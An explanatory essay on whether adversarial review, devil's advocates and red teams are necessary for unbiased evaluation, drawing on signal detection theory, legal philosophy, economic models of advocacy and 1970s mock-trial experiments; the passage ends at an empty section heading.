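# Whether adversarial review and red-teaming are necessary for unbiased evaluation

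## What unbiased evaluation means and what makes a review adversarial

To evaluate something is to judge it against a standard. A court evaluates the charge against a defendant, a journal's referee evaluates a manuscript, and an auditor evaluates a company's accounts. People who rely on a verdict can seldom check it directly, so their trust in it depends on their trust in how the evaluator reached it.

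One old way of earning that trust is to have someone oppose whatever is being evaluated. Courts in England and the United States hear two opposed lawyers. For centuries the Catholic Church appointed an official, popularly called the "devil's advocate", to argue against proposed saints. Armies, intelligence agencies and developers of artificial intelligence use red teams, which look for faults in a plan or system by acting as its opponent. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy.

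Many evaluations involve no opponent. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the work of the International Monetary Fund, says that independence minimizes bias and mentions no opposing party. This raises the question of whether opposition is necessary or whether independence, blinding and fixed procedures are enough. The question is hard to answer as people usually put it, because "unbiased" and "adversarial" each have several meanings.

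### Bias, noise and two kinds of mistake

In everyday speech, bias means prejudice. NICHD (the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development) distinguishes this from the scientific sense, in which an estimate is biased if it systematically distorts the true value of the thing measured, regardless of motive. A referee who wishes every author well but approves too many bad papers is biased in this sense, because the errors lean in one direction across many judgments.

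Noise is scatter between judgments of the same case, with no fixed direction. Olivier Sibony, a management scholar interviewed alongside the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in McKinsey Quarterly, gives the example of two doctors who diagnose the same patient differently, at least one of whom must be wrong. Averaging fifty readers' scores for a manuscript largely cancels the noise, but it does not remove a bias the readers share.

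In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman says that people can recognize bias in a single decision, as when an employer turns down a woman because she is a woman, but can never identify noise in one. That seems right about the causes of a decision, but measuring bias still takes many decisions and some way of knowing the right answers.

An evaluator who sorts items into faulty and sound can make two kinds of mistake, so two rates are needed to describe the result. The detection rate is the share of real faults that the evaluator reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the evaluator wrongly faults. Both come from signal detection theory, the study of decisions on uncertain evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why one rate is not enough with a memory test in which a person sees 25 faces, then sees the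 same 25 again and says whether each appeared before. Someone who remembers none of them can score 100% by always saying yes, so the test must include new faces to measure memory. Similarly, a referee tested only on flawed papers can get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

### One hundred reports, two readers

Suppose that 20 reports out of 100 are flawed. A fault-finder, who reads in order to object, and a neutral reader each go through the whole pile. (The figures are invented.)

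| | Fault-finder | Neutral reader |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reports flagged, of 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Sound reports flagged, of 80 | 24 | 4 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 5% |
| Missed flaws plus false alarms | 2 + 24 = 26 | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| Total flagged (20 would be right) | 42 | 14 |

The fault-finder catches nearly every flawed report but makes almost twice as many errors as the neutral reader. The fault-finder overcounts flawed reports by 22, while the neutral reader undercounts them by 6. So a reader can take a neutral stance and still give biased verdicts.

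Which reader is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed flaw is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the fault-finder's errors add up to 2*k* + 24 and the neutral reader's to 10*k* + 4, so the fault-finder is better when *k* is above 2.5. Someone checking aircraft parts would presumably put *k* far above that and prefer the fault-finder; a criminal court, where a "flag" is a conviction, would put it below 1. The share of flawed reports matters too. If each reader's rates of missed flaws and false alarms stayed the same, the fault-finder would make fewer errors than the neutral reader if more than about 38 reports in every 100 were flawed.

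The legal scholar Mirjan Damaska argues in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* that reducing false convictions at trial is a different goal from reducing wrong outcomes overall, and that the choice of how to distribute errors rests on values other than finding the truth.

Signal detection theory can also separate how well a reader tells flawed work from sound work from how readily the reader complains. The first is measured by *d′* ("d-prime"), which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate after each is converted to standard deviations on a normal curve. The fault-finder's *d′* is about 1.8 and the neutral reader's is about 1.6, so they are nearly equally good at telling the two apart. Most of the gap between their detection rates of 90% and 50% comes from the threshold, the amount of suspicion each reader needs before flagging a flaw. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive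 Science gives a similar example of two people who score 84% and 74% correct on a memory test but both have a *d′* of 2.0.

If researchers comparing adversarial with non-adversarial review report only that the adversarial reviewers found more faults, readers can't tell whether opposition made those reviewers better at detecting faults or just more willing to flag them. An instruction to flag more would increase that willingness just as well, with less effort.

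An unbiased evaluation can still be inaccurate. Suppose a reader missed 10 of the 20 flawed reports and wrongly flagged 10 sound ones. The reader's count of 20 flawed reports would be unbiased, but the reader would have misjudged 20 reports. People who call opposition necessary for unbiased evaluation often seem to mean that it is necessary for catching faults, which is a separate claim.

A reviewer who looks only for faults doesn't make the whole evaluation biased either. The philosopher Michael Scriven describes an inspector who visits a classroom on an announced date. A polished lesson is weak evidence of good teaching, since the teacher may have prepared it specially, while serious errors of content are fairly strong evidence of incompetence. In *Asymmetrical Tests*, Scriven argues that the visit isn't biased just because it reveals faults much better than merits, provided that other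 tests in the set compensate. He judges panels of experts the same way, by whether the panel as a whole is biased, and doesn't require every member to be undecided. On this view, the fault-finder's 42 flags could be a good first pass. If somebody else then cleared most of the 24 sound reports, the final verdicts might show very little bias.

### Four features under one word

"Adversarial" runs together at least four features of a review.

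- Independence: the reviewer does not belong to, or depend on, the party evaluated.
- A stake: the reviewer gains if the verdict goes against that party.
- A duty to find fault: somebody has assigned the reviewer to look for faults or argue against the proposal, whatever the reviewer believes.
- A right of reply: the party evaluated can see the case against it and answer before the decision.

A review can be adversarial without being hostile. *Aggression, Politeness, and Abstract Adversaries* explains the philosopher Trudy Govier's distinction between "minimal adversariality", which is merely taking up an opposing position, and the "ancillary" kind, which is the aggression that often comes with argument. Here, "adversarial" refers only to the minimal kind.

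Legal sources use "adversarial" and "adversary" for different features of a procedure. For the European Court of Human Rights, the right to an adversarial hearing is a right of reply, which in principle means that the parties have the opportunity to know of and comment on all the evidence and submissions meant to influence the court. Damaska calls a procedure "adversary" when the parties control the evidence, with each side calling and questioning its own witnesses before a passive decision-maker. In his nonadversary mode, the judge calls and questions the witnesses, usually after reading a file on the case, and the parties ask supplementary questions. The parties still argue over the evidence at the end, and the defence has the last word. A court can therefore be nonadversary in Damaska's sense and give a fully adversarial hearing in the European Court's sense.

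The European Union's AI Act uses the word in another way. *Recital 114* calls for "adversarial testing" of the most capable general-purpose models and allows the testing to be done internally or by independent outside testers. Adversarial testers in this sense must attack the model, but they do not have to be independent of its developer.

Five familiar kinds of review combine the features as follows. The entries describe usual practice, and exceptions are easy to find.

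| | Independence | Stake in the opposite verdict | Duty to find fault | Right of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial (the prosecutor) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Journal referee | Usually | Usually not | No; the task is to assess | Partial, through the editor |
| Devil's advocate in a group | Usually not | No | Yes | Yes |
| Red team | Varies | Varies | Yes | Optional |
| Outside auditor | Required, though the client often pays | No | No; the task is to check against a standard | Usually, on draft findings |

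The trial is the only row with all four, which may be why people use it as the model. It also divides the work among a prosecutor who attacks, a defence that replies, and a judge or jury with no stake who decides. Merging those roles causes problems. Where no prosecutor attends and the judge ends up presenting the case against the accused, the European Court of Human Rights sees a potential breach of impartiality.

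Journal referees are usually independent rather than adversarial, although they can look adversarial to an author who has just received a report. The typical referee works elsewhere, gains nothing from a rejection, and is asked by the editor to assess merits as well as faults. A referee with a competing manuscript does have a stake, and editors try to avoid such people. The number of errors referees catch is therefore evidence about independent review, but provides little evidence about adversarial review.

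The devil's advocate in a committee is close to the reverse case, with the duty but usually without independence or a stake. For example, a colleague who argues against a merger will still work in the merged company if it goes ahead.

Red teams are the hardest to classify. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes a structured effort to find flaws, often "in collaboration with developers of AI". Majumdar and colleagues go further, complaining that cybersecurity has made red-teaming strictly adversarial when it should be a collaborative inquiry into what an organization did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure. The right of reply also varies. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* sets mock attackers against a defending Blue Team, with a neutral White Team as referee, an arrangement similar to a trial.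 In the University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019), however, the Blue Team is optional. A report that somebody "red-teamed" a system therefore doesn't establish who attacked it, what they stood to gain, or whether anyone could answer them.

Rules for auditors are meant to keep them independent. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting AI systems, proposes safeguards for security audits such as rotating the assessors and separating audit from advice. It cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricts US auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audit. These rules remove reasons to be lenient, but they don't give the auditor anything to gain from finding problems.

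### Three strengths of the claim

"Opposition is necessary for unbiased evaluation" can mean that opposition is always necessary, that it is necessary under certain conditions, or, loosely, that it helps, and different evidence would refute each claim.

The universal claim is that no evaluation is unbiased without an opposed party, meaning someone who gains if the evaluation goes against the thing evaluated, or whose job is to argue against it. A single solid counterexample would refute this claim. It would need to be a set of verdicts with known right answers, reached without an opposed party, whose errors don't lean in one direction by more than a tolerance set beforehand. Some tolerance is needed because no evaluator can be expected to show exactly zero lean. Marking a multiple-choice exam against an answer key is an obvious candidate.

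Someone who claims that unbiased evaluation always requires adversarial review could defend the claim by broadening the meaning of "adversarial". In *Who's afraid of adversariality*, Dutilh Novaes describes two extreme positions, one of which is that argument is always adversarial, given a suitable concept of adversariality. If a lone reader who doubts her first impression counts as her own opponent, the claim becomes true by definition and no longer gives anyone a reason to hire a red team.

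Whether the law requires red-teaming is a separate question from whether unbiased evaluation requires it. According to *AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing the security of AI systems, recent government rules, including the EU's AI Act, declare red-teaming a necessity. A legislator can have good reasons for such a rule without believing that every other method is biased.

The conditional claim is that opposition is necessary in certain circumstances, such as when somebody has hidden the fault, the party evaluated controls the evidence, or the judge expects a particular answer. Arguments for opposition mostly rely on such circumstances. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, calls red-teaming "essential for discovering failures that ordinary usage may not reveal". This compares red-teaming only with ordinary usage; a much stronger comparison would be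 with independent testers who have the same access and hours and follow a fixed protocol. The claim would fail for a given condition if such testers reached verdicts without material bias under it. If the claim concerns hidden faults, they would also have to find those faults about as often as the adversarial team, without more false alarms. Defenders of the claim need to state its conditions before the test; otherwise they can exclude each counterexample as it turns up.

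Much of the literature supports only the claim that opposition is useful. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues for public red-teaming but grants that it is "not a silver bullet" and lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. Crombag (2003) reports in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* that the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker drew a stronger conclusion from their trial experiments in the 1970s, that adversarial procedure is superior at establishing facts and combating bias. Even this does not make adversarial procedure necessary, because other methods could still be adequate. To test whether opposition is useful, researchers could add an opposed reviewer to some evaluations and a second unopposed reviewer, equally skilled and equally paid, to others. The usefulness claim would be refuted if opposition improved neither *d′* nor the lean of the final verdicts.

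All these tests require someone to know the truth independently of the evaluation, and Damaska notes that nobody has a good way of establishing it in real trials. In 1975 he proposed filming a staged crime, such as a killing by a drunken driver, and watching the film repeatedly to list every observable fact. Experimenters would show the film to people who would serve as witnesses. Some fact-finders would then question the witnesses themselves, while others would listen to opposed lawyers do it. The experimenters would give some of each group a prior expectation of guilt and check everyone's findings against the list. Planting errors in a manuscript, or a fault in an AI model, would likewise provide known facts to check a review against. Damaska accepted that the experiment was somewhat artificial, because a laboratory trial can isolate questions of fact in a way that a real one can't, so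 he wanted the results read with caution.

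## The argument that opposed parties are needed

Philosophers, lawyers and economists have all argued that evaluation needs opposition, usually for different reasons. Put together, their reasons make an argument with five premises:

1. A lone evaluator settles on a view too early.
2. Neither effort nor procedure can correct this.
3. Someone with a motive to find fault finds what other people leave.
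4. A judge who hears both sides can tell who is right.
5. No arrangement without opposition does as well.

No single author seems to defend every premise on the list. The premise that nothing else works as well would make opposition necessary, but it is the hardest to establish because it covers every alternative anyone has devised or might devise.

### Settling too early

The worry about lone evaluators comes largely from law. In his essay *The Adversary System*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller described what happens when one person works through a case alone. Early on, the case starts to look familiar, and the evaluator gives it a label as a working guess to direct the inquiry. Evidence that fits the label then makes a strong impression while evidence against it gets little attention, so the guess becomes a conclusion. In Fuller's account, even a conscientious, unprejudiced judge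 with no stake in the case would do this. He thought that two opposed lawyers prevent it by keeping two readings of the case in front of the judge long enough to explore both.

Fuller thought that arguing each side in turn and then deciding the case was too much to ask of anyone, even a careful judge. To find the best arguments for the accused, the judge would have to identify with the accused, and then do the same for the prosecution. The judge would then have to become neutral again and be ready to reject some of his or her own best work. With two lawyers and a judge, each person has only one of these jobs.

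This is a claim about psychology, and researchers did not test it experimentally until they used mock trials in the 1970s. If the trouble is that judges conclude too soon, a rule that delays the conclusion might also help as much as an opponent would. A hospital, for example, could require doctors to write down three possible diagnoses before they order any tests. Fuller's argument deals with the judge who tries harder, but it barely addresses such rules.

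The philosopher John Stuart Mill had already made a broader case for opposition in *On Liberty* (1859). Defending freedom of speech, he claimed that people can rely on an opinion only if everyone has been free to attack it. He pointed out that even the Catholic Church listens to its devil's advocate. He also argued that someone who knows only one side of a case has no good grounds for preferring that side. In his view, such a person must hear the other side's arguments from "persons who actually believe them" and who will do their utmost for them, not only from a teacher who rejects them. This is an early version of the premise about motive, since Mill expected a believer to make a stronger case than someone summarizing it out of duty.

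Mill's position is weaker than the five-premise argument in two respects. He exempted mathematics, where "all the argument is on one side", and this exemption would presumably also cover the multiple-choice exam marked against an answer key. He also thought opposition mattered most in morals, religion and politics, though he didn't exempt natural science, because some other explanation of the same facts is always possible.

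Mill also allowed a substitute for real opponents. Where an important truth has none, he wrote, people must imagine them and supply them with the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could think of. An opinion counts as knowledge if its holder has gone through the process of active controversy, whether others forced it on him or he did it on his own. Mill thought that doing it alone took much more labour, but he didn't consider it impossible. He and Fuller disagree on this point, and the premise that effort can't correct a lone evaluator holds only if Fuller is right.

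Mill conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent proclaims it. He thought the benefit went to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander". His argument therefore requires a listener who has taken no side, and a company lacks one if it leaves its engineers and its red team to settle the matter between themselves.

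In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino argues that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, and that people who share an assumption tend not to notice it. For example, a team might test a drug only on men because everyone on the team assumes that women will respond the same way. Rechecking the results will not reveal the problem, however honest the team is. Somebody who doubts the assumption has to raise it. Longino therefore treats objectivity as a property of scientific communities and sets four conditions for it: public venues for criticism, shared standards, a community that changes its beliefs in response to criticism, and equal intellectual authority among its members.

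This supports the view that a lone evaluator makes errors that more effort doesn't fix, but it gives much less support to the claim that an opposed party is needed. The critics Longino describes must start from different assumptions, but they don't have to gain from a negative verdict or be assigned to attack. An independent reviewer from another field could meet all her conditions.

Janice Moulton criticised the adversary method in *A Paradigm of Philosophy* (1983). She argued that philosophers had come to treat exposure to the strongest opposition as the only proper way to evaluate work, and that this had distorted the subject. In her view, the method favours narrow claims that a counterexample can refute, and it leads people to judge claims in isolation even when they belong to a larger system of ideas. It also leads philosophers to concentrate on answering extreme opponents, such as the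 complete egoist in ethics, and to neglect questions that matter to people who aren't egoists.

Moulton's objection applies to the premise about motive, because an opponent looks for points that will defeat the other side, and these may not be the other side's actual errors. If the prosecution and the defence rely on the same flawed laboratory test, neither has a reason to attack it. Adding a third party with different interests could expose the flaw, but the improvement would then come from the variety of viewpoints, as Longino's account would predict.

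### Why advocates can be cheaper than investigators

Economists have defended the premise about motive more precisely. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why an organization might hire people to argue for causes rather than someone to look for the truth. Their explanation rests on what the organization can pay for, not on people settling too early, since everyone in the model is rational.

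*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) models a decision maker who can change a policy in either direction or keep the status quo. For example, she can raise a budget, cut it or leave it alone. Evidence for raising it and evidence for cutting it may each exist, independently of the other. If only one kind turns up, she follows it. If both turn up, they cancel out and she keeps the status quo, as she would if neither did.

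Searching for either kind of evidence requires an amount of effort *K* from an investigator and succeeds with probability *x*. The decision maker can see any evidence that is found, but she can't write an enforceable contract based on the evidence or the effort, because an outsider couldn't verify either one. Pay must therefore depend only on the decision, which an outsider can verify.

This makes it hard to motivate one person to search in both directions. An investigator who works hard and finds evidence on both sides leaves the status quo in place, and so does one who does nothing. Paying for the status quo would reward idleness, so the decision maker has to pay for a change. But then a thorough investigator can lose the payment by finding evidence on both sides.

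If *x* = 0.4, an investigator who makes one search produces a change 40% of the time. If she makes both searches, a change follows only when exactly one succeeds, which has a probability of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%. The second search raises her chance of being paid by only 8 percentage points, or *x*(1 − 2*x*), so the reward must be *K*/0.08 = 12.5*K* to cover that search's cost of *K*. She collects the reward 48% of the time, so her expected pay is 6*K* for work that costs her 2*K*.

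Suppose the decision maker hires two advocates. One looks only for reasons to raise the budget and gets paid only if it rises, while the other does the same for cuts. An advocate who doesn't search never gets paid. An advocate who searches wins when that search succeeds and the rival's fails, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*) = 0.24. A reward of *K*/0.24, or about 4.2*K*, is enough to make each advocate's expected pay equal the search cost *K*, so the two together cost 2*K*. Beniers and colleagues give the same formula for the reward, *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)], and confirm that it leaves an advocate with no surplus. The single investigator's 6*K* follows from the same assumptions.

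The saving depends heavily on how likely a search is to succeed. In general, the single investigator's expected pay is 2*K*(1 − *x*)/(1 − 2*x*).

| Chance that a search succeeds | Expected pay, one investigator | Expected pay, two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25*K* | 2*K* |
| 0.2 | 2.67*K* | 2*K* |
| 0.3 | 3.5*K* | 2*K* |
| 0.4 | 6*K* | 2*K* |
| 0.45 | 11*K* | 2*K* |
| 0.5 or more | No reward works | 2*K* |

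When evidence is rare, one investigator costs only a little more than two advocates. When a search succeeds at least half the time, a second search doesn't raise the chance of a change, and no payment tied to the decision will get a single investigator to do it. Advocates are necessary only in that last row. In the other rows, the single investigator collects the same evidence at a higher price, so the model shows that opposition is cheaper but not that it is more accurate. The figures also assume that she commits to both searches at the start. If she could see the first result before starting the second search, she would stop after a success, because finding more could only lose her the reward.

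The result changes if the decision maker can reward the evidence itself. She could then pay *K*/*x*, or 2.5*K*, for each piece. Each search would earn *K* on average, and one investigator would make both for 2*K*, the same total as the advocates. So an organization that can check findings loses this reason for using opposed parties. A software company can often check them, because an engineer can follow the steps in a bug report and see whether the bug reappears. *Advocates* is a better guide where findings are matters of judgment and the searchers care about little besides their pay.

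*Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, finds that partisans still cost less to hire than impartial agents when contracts reward the information provided. This is probably because people who already want a particular outcome need less pay to look for support for it. If so, a manager would not get the same saving by telling a neutral employee to play the opponent.

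*Conflicting tasks and moral hazard* (Hoppe and Kusterer, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment that found strong support for the basic incentive problem. The experiment used two tasks, and effort on one reduced the chance of success on the other. Subjects chose to make both efforts significantly less often when one person had both tasks than when two people had one each.

The advice can reverse, though, when tasks come one after the other. In *Should a Principal Hire One Agent or Two Agents*, Schmitz considers the case where success in the first task makes effort in the second less effective. Schmitz argues that it is then better to hire one person for both, because the second stage pays more after a success in the first, and the prospect of that pay makes the person work hard from the beginning.

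Advocates also become expensive when a search can take two periods. Beniers and colleagues point out that an advocate may learn halfway through that the rival has already found something, which leaves the status quo as the best result still available. To keep that advocate searching, the decision maker has to pay advocates when the status quo is kept, and so sometimes pays people who found nothing. Suppose that evidence for each cause exists half the time and that a period of searching finds it 80% of the time when it exists, so that *x* is again 0.4 at the start. By the formulas in *Sequential Advocacy*, each advocate then expects 7.5*K* for work that costs 1.6*K* on average. Having the advocates take turns removes the surplus, because the second one's pay can depend on what the first one found. But it also makes the decision slower or the search less complete, since each cause gets only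 one of the two periods.

### Reading a party's silence

In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, advocates have to find evidence. In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts had studied the case where interested parties already have the evidence and can hide it but not falsify it. Beniers and colleagues explain that the result depends on whether the judge is sophisticated, meaning that she understands the parties' motives and draws conclusions from what they leave out.

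For example, suppose that a manufacturer knows its product's safety score, from 1 to 10, and can either prove the score to an inspector or keep quiet. A sceptical inspector treats silence as a sign of a bad score. A manufacturer with a 10 will prove it. The inspector then knows that a silent manufacturer has at most a 9, so a manufacturer with a 9 gains by proving that too. The same reasoning applies to each lower score until only a manufacturer with a 1 has nothing to gain by proving it. The inspector therefore learns every score from one self-interested party, without hearing from an opponent.

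This works only if the inspector knows that the manufacturer has a score and can prove it. An unsophisticated judge learns only what somebody shows her. She benefits from parties with conflicting interests, because one will want to reveal whatever another wants to hide. Competition between the parties therefore substitutes for scepticism in the judge. A fixed rule can do the same. An inspectorate that counts every missing test result as a failure needs neither a clever inspector nor a rival manufacturer.

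Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, makes a stronger claim for opposed reports. He compares an arbitrator who investigates personally with one who relies on two self-interested parties. He finds that relying on the parties is strictly better, even when the arbitrator would be as well informed, on average, as they are, because improving a party's information has increasing returns, while improving the arbitrator's own information does not.

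A simplified example with invented figures shows how this can happen. A seller and a buyer disagree about whether goods were damaged before or after delivery, and the two possibilities are equally likely. An arbitrator who investigates alone learns the truth 60% of the time and otherwise guesses, so 20% of the rulings are wrong. Suppose the arbitrator instead relies on the parties, and the seller knows the truth 80% of the time and the buyer 40%, which also averages 60%. Each can prove what he knows and speaks only when it helps him. The arbitrator puts the burden of proof on the seller and rules for the buyer whenever the seller is silent. The ruling is wrong only when the truth favours the seller and he doesn't know it, which happens in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of cases. When the seller knows more, he reports more often, and his silence is stronger evidence for the buyer.

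The example depends on one party knowing more than the other. If both parties know the truth 60% of the time, the arbitrator learns nothing about who is right when both are silent, and the error rate returns to 20%. When the seller knows more, the buyer's evidence never changes a ruling, because the buyer already wins whenever the seller is silent. The arbitrator could get the same 10% error rate by questioning only the seller. So the gain comes from placing the burden of proof on a well-informed party with a motive to speak. A second party would matter more if the seller could forge documents and the buyer could expose the forgery.

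### When the judge makes mistakes

Other economic research weakens the premise that a judge who hears both sides can tell who is right. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial decision-making*, assume that the court already has all the evidence and that the parties disagree only about what it means. The plaintiff and the defendant each propose an interpretation that implies an amount of damages. The court tries to pick the interpretation under which the evidence is more likely. A party that exaggerates wins less often but gets a better result when it wins.

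If a court can always tell which of two accounts is more likely, neither party gains by exaggerating, because the opponent can win by offering an account slightly closer to the truth. Both parties therefore end up proposing the most likely account, and the court reaches the same answer as a neutral expert would. This is the strongest form of the argument for opposed parties, because the judge only has to compare two accounts and doesn't need to be able to work out the answer alone.

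A court that sometimes picks the less likely account does worse. In one worked example, the evidence consists of two observations, 0.2 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the most likely account puts damages at 0.349. The plaintiff claims 0.507 and wins 43% of the time, while the defendant claims 0.253 and wins 57%. The average award is 0.362, which is higher than 0.349 and so favours the plaintiff, whose account is less likely than the defendant's.

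The bias arises because the evidence lies nearer the bottom of the scale, which gives the plaintiff more room to exaggerate than the defendant. The plaintiff also does best to argue that observations vary widely, so that low ones count less against a high claim. Froeb and colleagues call this an "obfuscation strategy" and compare it to political campaigning.

The bias in this example is small, about 4% of the correct amount. The noise is much larger, since any single award is either 0.507 or 0.253, and the standard deviation of about 0.126 is roughly ten times the bias. If the court awarded a weighted average of the two claims, it would remove the noise but keep the bias. Both shrink as the court gets better at comparing accounts, and the bias also disappears as evidence accumulates.

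These results show that opposed parties don't guarantee an unbiased verdict, but not that a neutral expert would do better in practice. The benchmark is an expert who always identifies the most likely account, whereas real experts make mistakes, and a court that can't reliably rank two accounts may have trouble noticing those mistakes.

Parties can also distort the evidence itself. Emons and Fluet, in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, let each party misrepresent the evidence at a cost. In equilibrium, the two parties never both testify. The party that the evidence strongly favours testifies, and neither does when the evidence is close to what the arbiter expected. Emons and Fluet find that the adversarial procedure is better under some conditions and the inquisitorial one under others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that no arrangement without opposition does as well.

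Another difficulty is that opponents are often unequal. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Lawyers*, studied former judges in China who had left the bench to practise law. Their clients had an 8–23% higher win rate in otherwise identical lawsuits. A comparison of the lawyers' results in their home courts and elsewhere suggested that both skill and connections contributed. Some of the extra wins may be correct decisions that a weaker lawyer would not have secured, since good lawyers also bring better evidence and reasoning. But if the verdict in the same case depends on who argues it, the judge is responding to something besides who is right.

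When one side has much more at stake, the other may present no evidence. Gössl, Kusterer and Wambach (2019), in *Searching for evidence*, take the example of a company that wants to merge with a competitor and an antitrust authority that may oppose it. Clearing the merger can be worth a great deal of money to the company, while the authority's officials gain mainly in reputation and career prospects if they block it. In the model, the company always investigates all three issues in the case. The authority may then decide that its chance of winning is too low to justify searching at all, so the judge hears evidence only from the company.

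Gössl and colleagues propose restricting the number of issues that count. This reduces the company's lead and can make it worthwhile for the authority to search. The judge can no longer learn everything relevant, but what she does learn is more balanced, and under some conditions her decisions improve. Appointing an opponent therefore satisfies the premise about motive only if the opponent gains enough from winning to make the work worthwhile.

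### Trials as spending contests

Opposing parties each spend money to cancel out the other's spending, a cost that all these arguments can obscure. Economists following Gordon Tullock have modelled litigation as a contest of this kind. In one version, which builds on work by the legal economist Francesco Parisi, a patient sues a doctor for damages of 100. Each side chooses how much to spend on the case, neither gets the money back, and the higher spender wins. The judge's own investigation gives a head start to the rightful party, which is the doctor if he was careful and the patient if he was careless.

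With no head start, the two sides together spend 100 on average, which is the entire amount in dispute, and the rightful party wins only 50% of the time. If the rightful party has a head start of 40, the other side must outspend it by at least 40 to win, and average total spending falls to 100 − 40 = 60. The party in the wrong now spends nothing 40% of the time, and loses. In the other 60% of cases the rightful party wins 30% of the time, so its overall chance of winning is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58%.

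Experimenters tested this model on 234 students in Lausanne, who played doctors and patients for money. A head start of 20 represented an adversarial system and a head start of 70 an inquisitorial one. Each pair could settle before trial in some rounds but not in others. When they couldn't settle, litigants spent an average of 53.1 each in the adversarial version and 40.6 in the inquisitorial one, more than the 40 and 15 the model predicted. In the adversarial version, the two sides together spent about 106 to fight over 100. As predicted, careful doctors won more often with the larger head start and careless doctors won less often.

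The adversarial version's one advantage was that more disputes settled, 51.0% compared with 43.5% in the inquisitorial version. When settlement failed, however, adversarial litigants spent even more, at 74.6 each against 50.9. Some of that increase may reflect the kind of person who refuses to settle. When there was no chance to settle, doctors were careful in 56.0% of inquisitorial cases and 44.6% of adversarial ones, but this difference was not statistically significant once the experimenters accounted for the cost of care.

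The experiment is good evidence about spending but poor evidence about accuracy, because it had no judge and no evidence to weigh, and the experimenters always gave the head start to the rightful party. Fuller worried that an investigating judge would settle on the wrong party early. If a judge gave the head start of 40 to the wrong party, the rightful party's chance of winning would fall to 42%.

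Even so, an investigating judge in this model needs to favour the right side only slightly more than half the time to beat a pure contest, and total spending falls to 60 whichever side gets the head start. The threshold is low because a party's spending in the model helps it win without uncovering any facts. Dewatripont and Tirole instead assume that advocates' effort produces evidence, so how much opposition contributes to accuracy depends on how far lawyers' work uncovers facts.

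## What courtroom experiments found about opposed advocates

In a mock trial, experimenters control what facts there are to find, so they can test how well lawyers uncover them. The best-known series of these experiments began at the University of North Carolina in the early 1970s. Thibaut, Walker and a graduate student, Allan Lind, tested two arguments for adversarial trials. Fuller's was that opposed lawyers stop a judge from settling on a view too early. The other was that lawyers uncover more facts when they gain by winning.

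### One speaker or two

A 1972 experiment concerned a tavern fight in which a man responded to an assault with force. The researchers wrote 50 short statements of fact, half suggesting the force was lawful self-defence and half suggesting it wasn't. College students acted as judges. Half of them first heard about cases in which similar acts had mostly been unlawful, which led them to expect guilt.

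In the adversary version, one student sat at a table marked "prosecution" and read out the 25 damaging statements, while another sat at a table marked "defense" and read out the 25 favourable ones. In the nonadversary version, one person read out all 50, with the damaging and favourable statements still grouped separately.

Judges with no prior expectation reached much the same verdicts whether one person read everything or two people split the reading. Judges who expected guilt voted guilty significantly more often when one person read everything. This fits Fuller's prediction, since the second speaker made a difference only when judges had an expectation to counteract.

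The gap was widest partway through the trial, when the judges who expected guilt had heard only the damaging statements. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed Thibaut and Walker's book on these experiments in 1977, suggest that this happened because people discount what a prosecutor says, expecting him to be one-sided, but may assume that a lone presenter is balanced. If so, the judges mistook the first half of the lone presenter's account for a balanced one, and a warning that the other side's facts were still to come might have helped as much as a second speaker did.

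Damaska accepted the result but argued that it had little bearing on how courts find facts. The student judges examined no evidence. They heard statements they apparently took to be true and only had to decide whether the force was lawful. Damaska thought this was closer to hearing closing speeches, which continental courts already hear from both sides. He also pointed out that the judge in a nonadversary trial questions the witnesses, whereas the judges in both versions of the experiment just listened. Somebody had already sorted the facts into damaging and favourable, and the versions differed only in whether one person or two read them out.

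He also objected that the case had no right answer. The judges who followed their expectation, rather than those who resisted it, may have been correct. Without right answers, nobody can calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The expectation may even have been reasonable, because someone who hears that most similar acts were unlawful has learned something about such acts.

The 25 statements on each side also made the case unusually even, so a weak expectation could tip it. Damaska suspected that the difference might disappear if the judges had to find guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. He concluded, fairly it seems, that the experiment supported only the claim that in close cases, two people summing up established facts counteract an expectation of guilt better than one person does.

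The researchers had anticipated part of this criticism. They acknowledged that their judges were passive, but thought that the single presenter was still a considerable step towards a pure nonadversary model. Thibaut and Walker, two leading advocates of adversarial trials, later moved closer to their critics on the question of truth, whether or not Damaska had persuaded them. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes a 1978 article in which they distinguished disputes about what is true from disputes about how to divide something fairly. They recommended inquisitorial procedure for purely scientific questions, where the aim is truth, and adversarial procedure for legal cases, all of which they treated as conflicts of interest.

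### Searching harder when the facts are bad

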